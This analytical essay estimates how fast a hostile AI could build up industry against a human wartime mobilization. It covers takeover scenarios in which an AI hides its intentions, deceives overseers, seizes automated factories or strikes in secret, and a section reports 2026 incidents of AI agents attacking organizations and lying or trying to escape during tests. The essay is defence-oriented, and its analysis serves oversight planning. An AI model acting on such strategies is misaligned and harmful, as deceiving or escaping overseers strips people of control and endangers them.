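The results below assume that k is 3. The United States now invests about 13 per cent of its output in physical capital.

| Share invested, s | T if g = 0.6 | T if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15.0 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 22.7 years |

Cutting the outside investment to less than a hundredth adds only eight years at the faster growth rate, because an industry whose growth compounds soon supplies most of its own capital. At the slower rate, the same cut adds almost sixteen years.

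Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries and keeps American living standards from falling. He uses energy output to measure the size of the economy, since every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. Machinery and metals output doubles within months because it starts small. Energy output takes 2.4 years to double with plants staffed around the clock and no construction delays, and four to five years with realistic delays and some growth in consumption. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes half a year to start working, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With 30 per cent invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

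The model probably overestimates growth in the early years. It assumes each industry starts out as efficient as it is now, but new plants such as Willow Run have often started badly. Binder accepts that the first automated construction projects may be slow, but he thinks industry may have moved a long way towards automation before AI can replace every worker, which would shorten the transition.

### From human workers to nanotechnology

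Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated a similar initial speed using simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect industrial growth to go through three stages.

AI systems would first direct human workers. They might watch each worker through a phone camera and give advice, or reorganize whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work could double it again. They round this to a one-time tenfold gain. The figure depends on average workers and firms catching up with the best ones. But part of the measured difference between firms comes from prices and location, which advice can't change.

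Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of the robot population in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which each year produces about half as much value as its physical capital is worth. That capital might therefore reproduce itself in two years, or in about one if AI systems managed it better. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, which pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human planning lowers it to a year or less. Both methods use prices from an economy that such growth would transform, so their agreement supports the estimates less than it appears to.

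In the last stage, very small machines would assemble goods from tiny parts. Davidson and Hadshar argue that small things reproduce faster, and point to fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. They therefore treat days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines could double. Animals show that complicated physical things can copy themselves quickly. But a rat eats food that other organisms have made, while an industrial system would have to refine its own metals and make its own computer chips.

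Davidson and Hadshar rely on learning curves to get from yearly doublings to weekly ones. In most industries they looked at, costs halve after production doubles one to five times. If robots become half as expensive to make, their population can grow twice as fast. Suppose the cost halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the following three take three months each, so the number of robots grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years.

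Davidson and Hadshar calculate that doubling times could fall below a day before robots filled the Earth. This result depends heavily on the learning rate, which is how quickly the cost of robots falls as their number grows. If the cost halves with every three doublings, getting from a doubling time of a year to under a day takes 27 doublings. Starting from 5 million robots, that would produce about 670 trillion, or more than four on every square metre of land, so they would have to be far smaller than today's. If the cost halved with every doubling, reaching the same speed would take only about 2.6 billion robots. Nobody has reliable data on the learning rate for robots.

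### Robot production now

Davidson and Hadshar report that the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 540,000 new industrial robots in 2024. Most were arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place, so they could not serve as general replacements for workers.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated the potential production of humanoid robots from the supply of their parts. It considered 5 to 15 million a year plausible by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. The lower figure is about nine times the number of industrial robots installed in 2024. Epoch AI also found that production of established kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months during periods of growth.

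Binder's transition model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, with plants staffed around the clock. He finds the early part broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, which suggests that the parts industry could support his model's first few years. But both are projections, and neither estimates when robots will be able to do the work. Even millions of robots would not start an industrial explosion if they were too clumsy to do it.

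### If some tasks still need people

Binder's result depends most on full automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back the rest of production "weak links". They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their total factor productivity would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023, even with machines improving as they did. Overall growth can therefore be slow even when some tasks progress rapidly.

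Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If humans were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. His estimate depends on any worker being able to do any remaining task. If that task were repairing the machines that print advanced chips, millions of former lorry drivers would not help much. The estimate also depends on people being willing to work for the AI-run industry, which a hostile AI could not count on.

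Chips might be a bottleneck even with full automation. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that chip production would be the hardest part of industry to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital in his model and that an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. But he acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his tables might not show a shortage within a broader industry. The reader still doubted that more spending would speed up such a complicated supply chain. That doubt seems reasonable, especially for the first few doublings.

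### Demand and physical limits

Another reader asked who would buy all this output if people stayed in control. Other commenters answered that states might build weapons against one another without limit, or that rulers might want enormous projects. Lack of demand could limit growth in a peaceful economy, where people might prefer more leisure or services to more factories, but it would do little to limit an AI that wanted industrial power for its own purposes.

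The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticizes earlier forecasts for relying on a model in which output rises in proportion to capital. Binder's calculation also assumes this once robots count as capital. He measures how much capital each industry needs, while the simpler model uses a single number, but his measurements come from an economy growing by a few per cent a year. They can't show whether output would keep rising in proportion to capital through ten doublings.

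Rapid growth can't continue forever, because energy use would eventually overheat the planet. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that more efficient technology leads people to use more of it, so total energy use keeps rising, and that physical limits therefore rule out explosive growth. A rough calculation suggests that the limits are further away than the paper implies. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the economy and its energy use both doubled six times, waste heat from fuel and reactors would be about 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, which would warm the planet roughly as much as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. That would be a serious problem, but the economy would already be 64 times larger.

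Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, commented that the series shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

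### When the owner is a hostile AI

People help start the transition Binder describes. Investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction crews, and he thinks more humans might work in factories during the boom. A hostile AI could get this help only if it hid its intentions, paid people who didn't know whom they were working for, or had a government on its side. Otherwise the share s in his formula would be whatever it could steal or make itself. If that share were 0.1 per cent of a large economy's output, the AI would need more than twelve years to match that economy, even at his faster growth rate.

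A hostile AI would also need land, mines and trade routes. Binder's tables treat the United States as a closed economy that can expand every industry it needs, but an AI that had seized one region would lack some materials. Dysprosium, a rare earth used in magnets for motors that run hot, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Lacking a material can stop production even if it makes up a tiny share of costs, so the AI would have to hold the mines, buy from someone who did, or redesign its motors.

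The model also assumes that nobody attacks the factories. Destroying equipment has the same effect on growth as making it wear out faster. If attackers wrecked 30 per cent of the AI's capital each year, its growth rate would fall from 0.59 to about 0.29, and its doubling time would rise from 14 months to 29. Losses of around 60 per cent a year would stop growth altogether. An AI-run industry would be easiest to hold back at the start, when it had few sites and still bought many of its parts from people, if people knew where those sites were.

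## Human mobilization and AI-run industry compared

Binder expects an AI-run industry to double its output about once a year. Arms production in past mobilizations often doubled faster. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared yearly growth before and after sudden jumps in demand. The table converts their results into doubling times and lists them with other wartime rates and the projections for AI.

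| Output | Doubling time (months) | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 | Observed | Denain and Rivière |
| American tanks, Second World War | 6 | Observed | Denain and Rivière |
| American fighters, Second World War | 8 | Observed | Denain and Rivière |
| American combat munitions, 1940–43 | 8 | Observed | Mark Harrison |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 13 | Observed | Denain and Rivière |
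| Russian large-calibre ammunition, 2021–25 | 12 | Observed (intelligence estimate) | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service |
| American and EU shells, war in Ukraine | 16 | Observed | Denain and Rivière |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 30 | Observed | Denain and Rivière |
| Established kinds of robot after a jump in demand | 10–16 | Modelled | Denain and Rivière |
| AI-run industry, current methods, all output reinvested | 9–14 | Modelled | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
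| AI-run industry, half of output reinvested | 20 | Modelled | Binder |
| AI-run industry, methods chosen for cheap robot labour | 4–8 | Modelled | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
| Electricity in the change to AI-run industry | About 48, then about 24 | Modelled | Binder |

The observed rates depend heavily on which years and factories an analyst counts. Harrison's annual figures give a doubling time of 8 months for Soviet tanks between 1940 and 1942, rather than 13. Ukraine's planned purchases of FPV drones implied a doubling in under 8 months, while world output took 30 months to double, probably because the world figure starts from a larger industry.

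Nobody has observed an AI-run industry, so all its rates are estimates that assume machines can do every job. The rate for established robots is also a projection. Denain and Rivière applied the speed-up from past wars to today's robot output, assuming that people would still run the factories. Because the projection already assumes a wartime speed-up, its closeness to the wartime rates is not evidence that robot makers could match them.

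Historical growth rates can also overstate what factories could make. If demand jumped, those rates would put output of humanoid robots at 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After examining factories and parts, Denain and Rivière thought only 5 to 10 million plausible. The scarcest parts were precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production of these gears is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

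### Moving capacity and adding it

Mobilization mostly shifts existing capacity into arms production, so arms output can multiply while the whole economy grows much more slowly. This growth in arms output stops once the government has shifted all the capacity it can.

The larger the share of its income a country already spends on war, the fewer times it can double output by moving resources into war production. American war spending rose from 2 per cent of national income in 1940 to 45 per cent in 1944, or about 4.5 doublings. Output of combat munitions rose 28-fold in the same years, or 4.8 doublings. The comparison is loose, because military spending also covers soldiers' pay and food, but it suggests that moving resources explains most of the growth in munitions output. The United States spent 3.1 per cent of GDP on its military in 2025, so it has fewer than four doublings left before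 it reaches 45 per cent. Russia, at 7.5 per cent, has about two and a half.

People can add capacity too, but more slowly. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to convert, and building one took four years even with huge government funding. Denain and Rivière report that Ford took 8 to 10 months to refit a large car plant in Louisville for electric vehicles, while a new factory outside China typically takes two years or more. New factories also need workers, and a fully mobilized country has to take them from other factories or the army.

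An AI-run industry would build its own workers. Binder points out that people now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did the research. Such an industry could keep doubling in size after a human mobilization had levelled off, until it ran short of energy or materials.

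### An illustrative race

Suppose people have 100 units of industrial capacity and move 40 of them into war production, at a steady pace, over three years. A hostile AI starts with 0.1 units, or 0.1 per cent of human capacity, and reinvests everything it makes. Neither side attacks the other, and total human capacity stays the same. The time the AI needs to match the full human war effort is

t = T × log₂(40/A)

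where T is its doubling time and A is its starting capacity. With A at 0.1, it needs about 8.6 doublings.

| AI's starting capacity (% of human capacity) | Doublings needed | Time if it doubles yearly | Time if it doubles quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.0 | 12.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 years | 6 months |

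The starting share matters as much as the speed of doubling. An AI that starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year would wait 8.6 years. Doubling four times as fast would cut the wait to 2.2 years, and starting at 10 per cent while still doubling yearly would cut it to 2.

Growing every quarter would be very hard. It is faster than any of Binder's rates in the table, and it would require building factories much faster than anyone does now or using technology that nobody has yet.

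The starting share is harder to estimate because it could vary widely. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Denain and Rivière report that most current models can do little useful work. A hostile AI without human help would therefore start today with almost no industry. An AI that took over a heavily automated economy might start with a third of the world's capacity or more.

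### Weapons or more factories

The AI in this race builds no weapons, so it has none when its capacity matches that of the human war effort after 8.6 years. By then, people have made about seven years' worth of weapons at their full wartime rate.

The AI can't use the same output for both growth and weapons. If it puts half its output into weapons from the start, its growth rate halves, and it needs 80 units of capacity to make as many weapons as the 40 human units. Starting from 0.1 per cent, it would then match human arms output after about 19 years instead of 8.6. If reinvesting everything would have doubled its capacity every quarter, it would take 4.8 years instead of 2.2.

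An AI that expected a long conflict would want to put off arming. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries that start at the same size, where one reinvests everything it produces and the other reinvests half. After two years the first has twice the production of the second and could switch to making weapons, but it has to survive those two years with the weapons it already had.

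In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of an AI takeover, the AI avoids this problem because governments protect it. The United States and China, each afraid of the other, set up special zones where AI systems plan the factories. Some of the output goes to weapons, but most goes to building more factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. That is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière thought plausible for two years later, though the scenario assumes much more capable managers. The zones double in less than a year because they can also buy goods from the human economy, which an AI openly at war with people could not do.

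### Attacks on factories

Attacks would delay a slow-growing AI industry far more than a fast-growing one. If people destroyed a quarter of the AI's plant every year, an industry that started at 0.1 per cent and would otherwise double yearly would take 14.8 years to match them instead of 8.6. One that would otherwise double quarterly would take 2.4 years instead of 2.2. To stop the growth, people would have to destroy half the plant in each doubling time, which is a year in the first case and three months in the second.

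The AI would gain much less in this race by attacking human factories than by protecting its own small industry. If it permanently stopped a quarter of the human war plants, it would need 8.2 doublings instead of 8.6, which saves about five months at one doubling per year. Sabotage could still help protect the AI's industry by reducing the weapons people had for attacking its factories.

Cutting off trade would also set the AI back. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that no country can make everything it needs, and gives the example of a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A one-time loss of that size would erase 1.6 doublings of an AI-run industry's growth. The figure is only an illustration, and a small industry cut off from its suppliers would probably lose more. A commenter on the forum version of the essay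 thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a large enough lead in AI. But this assumes that other countries neither attack it nor impose a very strict embargo, and a hostile AI that had revealed itself could expect both.

### Trustworthy AI and better weapons

People might have AI systems and robots they could trust. If they ran 10 units of automated industry, a hostile AI started with 0.1 units, and both doubled every year, the human industry would always be 100 times larger. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

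Forethought argues that an automated economy could grow faster as it gets larger. If two separate blocs had the same technology, the larger would then pull further ahead, and a bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought's argument is about rival countries, but the same effect would favour people over a hostile AI if they held most of the world's industry and had equally good technology.

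The assumption that people would have equally good technology is a strong one. Forethought thinks it would be hard to stop rivals from obtaining a new robot and taking it apart, so people might be able to copy some of the AI's inventions. The commenter expects much less to leak once no human knows how the technology works. People would also have to be right about which AI systems to trust. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems secretly agree to support each other against humans while their governments arm against one another.

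The AI's weapons might also be better. If each one were as effective as ten human-made weapons, the AI would need 3.3 fewer doublings, the same reduction as if it had started with ten times the capacity. The scenario includes insect-sized drones that poison soldiers without being noticed, but it offers no evidence that such weapons would work as described. The Soviet Union gained a great deal from mass-producing simple weapons in the Second World War, but its weapons were broadly similar to Germany's. Numbers would matter much less if one side's weapons could destroy the other's with almost no losses.

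People also have powerful weapons that are already built. The AI in *AI 2027* delays an open takeover partly because people still have nuclear weapons and might be able to stop it permanently.

### Who controls the automated factories

A hostile AI might already be running many human factories when the conflict begins, instead of having only separate factories of its own, as assumed in the race so far. Suppose 30 of the 100 human units are automated, and people put 40 per cent of whatever capacity they keep into war production.

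| What happens to the automated factories | Human war output | AI's starting capacity | Doublings the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control of them | 40 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| People shut them down | 28 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| The AI takes control of them | 28 | 30 | None |

If people shut the automated factories down, they lose 30 per cent of their war output, but this brings the AI only half a doubling closer to matching them. If the AI takes the factories over, its capacity exceeds the full human war effort on the first day, before people have converted any plants. If people can keep the factories and use them to build more, the AI may never catch up. Because control of the factories could decide the race for either side, a reliable way to disable them, even permanently, could be worth far more than the output people would lose.

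This also makes it risky to use AI to speed up a mobilization. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems persuade each government that the other is building terrifying weapons, and the governments hand over factory planning and much of their militaries in response. The AI gets its starting share from a human arms race, without fighting for it. In the scenario's other ending, officials slow down, catch the AI lying about its research, and shut it down before the handover.

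A government could also lose control of factories it never meant to hand over. The AI that schedules production, the company that updates the robots and the staff who can cut the power might each be able to stop a plant. Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, requiring set levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They accept that almost any restriction on what robots can do would have an economic cost, but they think it will probably be too late to build the necessary institutions once the technology has arrived.

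According to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to assemble other robots at a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001. An AI that seized such a plant would still need parts and electricity, so people could stop production by cutting off either. That would be much harder if the AI also controlled the suppliers.

Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory, for example. No single government could then switch off all the automated plants, though the AI would also have to win over more than one government to secure them that way.

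### When a human surge would be enough

If people need three years to mobilize, they can finish before the AI matches them only if it starts with little industrial capacity. If the AI's capacity doubles every year, it has to start at less than 5 per cent of human capacity. That limit falls to about 0.6 per cent if the AI's capacity doubles every six months, and to 0.01 per cent if it doubles every three months.

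An industry that keeps growing will eventually overtake one that has levelled off, so people who finished first would still have to use their lead to win. They could destroy or capture the AI's factories faster than it could replace them, or build up automated industry that they controlled. Their chances would be best against an AI that started with very little industry, doubled it no faster than once a year and couldn't hide its factories. It would also help if the AI needed human workers for the slowly improving tasks that Jones and Tonetti call weak links, because people could refuse to do them.

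A human surge would probably fail if the AI already ran a large share of industry and people could not shut it down. It would probably also fail against an industry that doubled every few months in places people could not find or reach, or against weapons so good that human numbers hardly mattered. Even with every industrial advantage, people could lose if the fighting ended before their new weapons arrived.

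## Whether the conflict would last long enough for production to matter

New weapons would help against a hostile AI only if people could still fight when the weapons arrived, a year or two after mobilization began. Writers on AI takeover disagree about whether people could fight for that long. Some expect the AI to prepare in secret and win with one attack. Others think it would depend on human workers for too long to risk an open war. In *AI 2027*, the AI cooperates with people until they have built it an industry of its own.

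All of these arguments are about future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not make humanity lose control. Axios adds that AI systems would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

### One attack after secret preparation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect people to lose any conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity has "essentially already lost" once such an opponent exists.

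In an online discussion, Yudkowsky described a possible attack in which the AI hides its hostility while it raises its chance of success from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9999. It acts only when waiting longer would gain it almost nothing. Microscopic machines then kill everyone within the same second, so nobody has time to respond. Yudkowsky presents this as the minimum such an AI could do, since a smarter planner could presumably do better.

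In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could win even if they were no more capable than people, because there would be so many of them. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

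Karnofsky's AIs would still need somewhere to work that people couldn't shut down. They might use money or threats to get people to rent servers and land for them, or deceive a company about what its own servers were doing. They could then develop weapons and build military robots at this headquarters before attacking.

None of the three writers says how many days or weeks the fighting would last, but Karnofsky's account leaves people more time than Yudkowsky's. He imagines that a headquarters might become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, while the full scale of the threat remained unclear. A government that took the threat seriously could start to mobilize during that standoff.

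Both accounts depend on the AI getting close to certain victory before anyone stops it. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, replies that writers on AI risk focus on the most capable system and neglect the faulty ones that come before it. A faulty AI might attack too early, fail and alert everyone.

If 50 AI systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of making an attempt that failed in public, there would be a 92 per cent chance of at least one such attempt. The chances would not be independent if many of the systems were copies of the same model, because a reason for one copy to wait would be a reason for all of them to wait. However, an AI that expected its developer to replace it might not be able to wait until it was almost certain to succeed.

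Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be warnings but doubt they will be clear. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape during laboratory tests, and people have mostly paid little attention. So titotal's argument gives a good reason to expect failed attempts, but a much weaker reason to expect governments to rearm in response.

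### An AI that still needs people

The research project AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or make new chips.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has proposed a criterion for when this would stop being true. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz for silicon, run the chip plants and build data centres. In January 2026 she wrote that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

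The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about robotics for years, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he recalls seeing a simple delivery robot that worked so well he expected to find it everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown, but its robots were still far from everywhere. He also thinks humanoid robots break down too often and have much worse hands than people do.

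Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Many workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable. She also expects the systems to get better at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

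Lee's delivery robots are weak evidence about chip plants, because the robots earned far less than a faster chip plant would. His point about breakdowns is harder to answer, since an AI that had lost its human mechanics would need robots to repair its robots. Cotra thinks an AI might avoid the problem by developing tiny self-replicating machines, which would also give Yudkowsky's AI the industry it needed. Lee suspects developing them would take decades.

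A RAND study of human extinction also found that self-sufficiency matters. Michael Vermeer, who led it, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that an AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to kill everyone with any of them. The AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, people who would help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the first attack and it would have to keep hunting them.

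Extinction might take years even if organized resistance ended in the first week, so a slow extinction doesn't show that people could keep factories running. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. These survivors, scattered around the world, might eventually rebuild a population, but they could not produce missiles.

An AI that needed workers would have a reason not to kill them, but it could still try to rule them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people did essential physical jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI to use people's computers, machines and laboratories until it has built better ones, in "Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization" from *If Anyone Builds It*. Germany similarly took over French industry, along with its workforce,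 in 1940.

But workers who are still needed can refuse to work. People could also cut off the AI's supplies. Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need in order to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Most data centres would stop within days of losing power, once their backup fuel ran out. Closing the chip plants would take much longer to weaken the AI, because it could keep using the chips it had.

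An AI's dependence on people could therefore make the conflict short, with people winning before they had made any new weapons. The fighting would last longer, and a production surge would have time to help, if people could not cut off the AI's supplies without starving themselves, or if the AI held enough territory to protect those supplies.

### An AI that waits until people have built its industry

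In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the American government uses its most capable AI to industrialize as fast as possible and build large numbers of robots. The AI persuades people to go along with this, and those who object lose credibility. Others trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery. Once there are enough robots to keep its industry going, the AI kills everyone with biological weapons.

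In this scenario, governments are arming against one another. By the time they could recognize the AI as the enemy, they have no industry independent of it left to mobilize. The AI overcomes their surge capacity without having to destroy or outproduce it.

The scenario depends on people trusting the AI for years without finding convincing evidence against it. This long delay is the scenario's most helpful feature for defenders, because it gives people time to look for that evidence. The AI would have to deceive every inspector, and it could make a revealing mistake in each new use. In the scenario's other ending, the AI company's safety researchers, helped by outside experts, catch it lying.

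But a government that was getting richer and better armed might not look very hard. *AI 2027* says it aims for predictive accuracy, but it also describes its scenario as one of many possible futures. It helps show how mobilization could go wrong but gives no reliable estimate of how likely that is.

Governments could monitor part of this process without knowing what any AI intended. Cotra guesses that sustaining the AI systems now running takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to estimate the number more carefully and track it as automation spreads. If it fell towards a few thousand, governments would know they were losing the protection they get from AI's dependence on people. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the remaining workers are essential, so governments might not know exactly when they had lost that protection.

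### How long it takes to identify an attacker

Governments mobilize against enemies they have recognized, and several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long recognition might take. In the best documented one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of the investigations.

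| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their investigations | 46 |

OpenAI identified the attackers a week after the attack ended. Other cases took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during faulty tests that began in April, at least three months earlier, according to the Anadolu Agency. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer, the Associated Press reported. Disclosure dates set only an upper limit on how long detection took, because a company may know about an incident for weeks before announcing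 it.

A nine-day delay would take up little of a two-year war, but a government could lose the kind of war Yudkowsky describes before it knew who was attacking. In the slower conflicts, the time governments take to decide what to do would probably matter more than the time they take to identify the AI.

But these incidents are poor guides to a planned attack. OpenAI's agents ran on systems that OpenAI could inspect, and the company was willing to investigate itself. METR found that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, and they had no long-term plan to protect. An AI trying to seize power might delete records or plant false evidence against a foreign government, which could delay attribution for months or start a war with that government.

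An attack on factories and power stations would be much easier to notice than an intrusion into one company. People would know within hours that something was wrong, even if they didn't know who was behind it. The record includes only incidents that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many an AI has hidden.

### Mobilizing before an attack

States have often started to rearm before anyone attacked them, usually because a rival had done something hard to ignore. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and within about two months Britain enlarged its plans to expand its own. Roosevelt likewise made his request of May 1940 in response to the German attack on France.

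Written warnings have had less effect. In April 1950 American officials recommended a large military build-up in a secret paper, NSC-68, but President Harry Truman did not approve it until September, after North Korea had invaded the South. By 1953 American military spending had roughly tripled as a share of GDP. Still, because of the paper, officials had a programme ready when politicians wanted one.

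The nearest equivalent for AI would be a failed takeover, or an attack on one country that left others time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a disaster would be enough by itself. They note that after COVID-19, governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists had not ruled out a laboratory leak. They contrast this with the response to the attacks of September 2001, after which the United States invaded Iraq, as some officials had already wanted to do for other reasons. In both cases, the response depended more on people's earlier plans than on the event.

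Two other papers on AI risk disagree about how likely a useful warning is, but both recommend preparing now. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines possible disasters involving pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly none would produce an adequate response. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more optimistic that a public failure will come before a catastrophe, because AI abilities have developed unevenly, but says almost nobody is planning for such a failure.

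Waiting would do more harm if AI also sped up technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a century of progress compressed into a decade. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. People and institutions would not speed up tenfold just because their technology had. In 2020, American regulators met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

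Some measures therefore have to be ready in advance. Gruetzemacher warns that certain incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. For accidents, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting control, he prefers a planned series of increasingly strong steps that officials are already authorized to take. He also wants people to keep physical switches that can shut down energy supplies quickly. These measures could prolong a conflict that people would otherwise lose before their factories could help.

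Governments could justify much of the industrial preparation without agreeing about the threat from AI, because spare transformers and respirators would also be useful in a war between states or a pandemic. A general expansion of arms production is harder to justify without a recognized enemy, and it could be dangerous if governments used untrustworthy AI to run it, as in *AI 2027*. If governments mobilized early, people would still need to be able to operate the new plants, or at least shut them down.

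### Where the views part

The three views differ over four facts.

| | One attack | An AI that needs people | An AI that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | It hides its preparations | People find out while they can still cut its supplies | It hides its intentions, while people help build its industry |
| Self-sufficiency | It has this or can get it quickly | It won't have this for years or decades | It gets this from people |
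| Speed of attack | Too fast for any response | Slow, because it must keep workers and infrastructure | Fast, after years of peace |
| Human unity | Comes too late to matter | Enough people refuse to serve it | Governments fear one another more than the AI |

Self-sufficiency is the easiest of these to study in advance, because researchers can count the workers in power stations and chip plants. Secrecy is much harder to study, because tests can show that a particular AI can deceive people but can't establish that no AI is doing so undetected. The speed of attack remains very uncertain even with evidence from today's systems, because it depends partly on weapons that nobody has invented yet.

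Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning. The comparison could also apply to the defenders. Almost everyone would lose from a takeover, so people might unite against it faster than they do in a civil war, where many expect to gain. But an AI could offer individuals money or safety, and a government might accept its help against a rival.

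How united people would have to be to stop a hostile AI depends on how many workers it needs. If it needed 20 million, it would have to recruit or coerce about one in 250 of the world's working-age people, including many with rare skills, and a widespread refusal to work could stop it. If it needed only 10,000, or one in 500,000, it could probably find them however united everyone else was.
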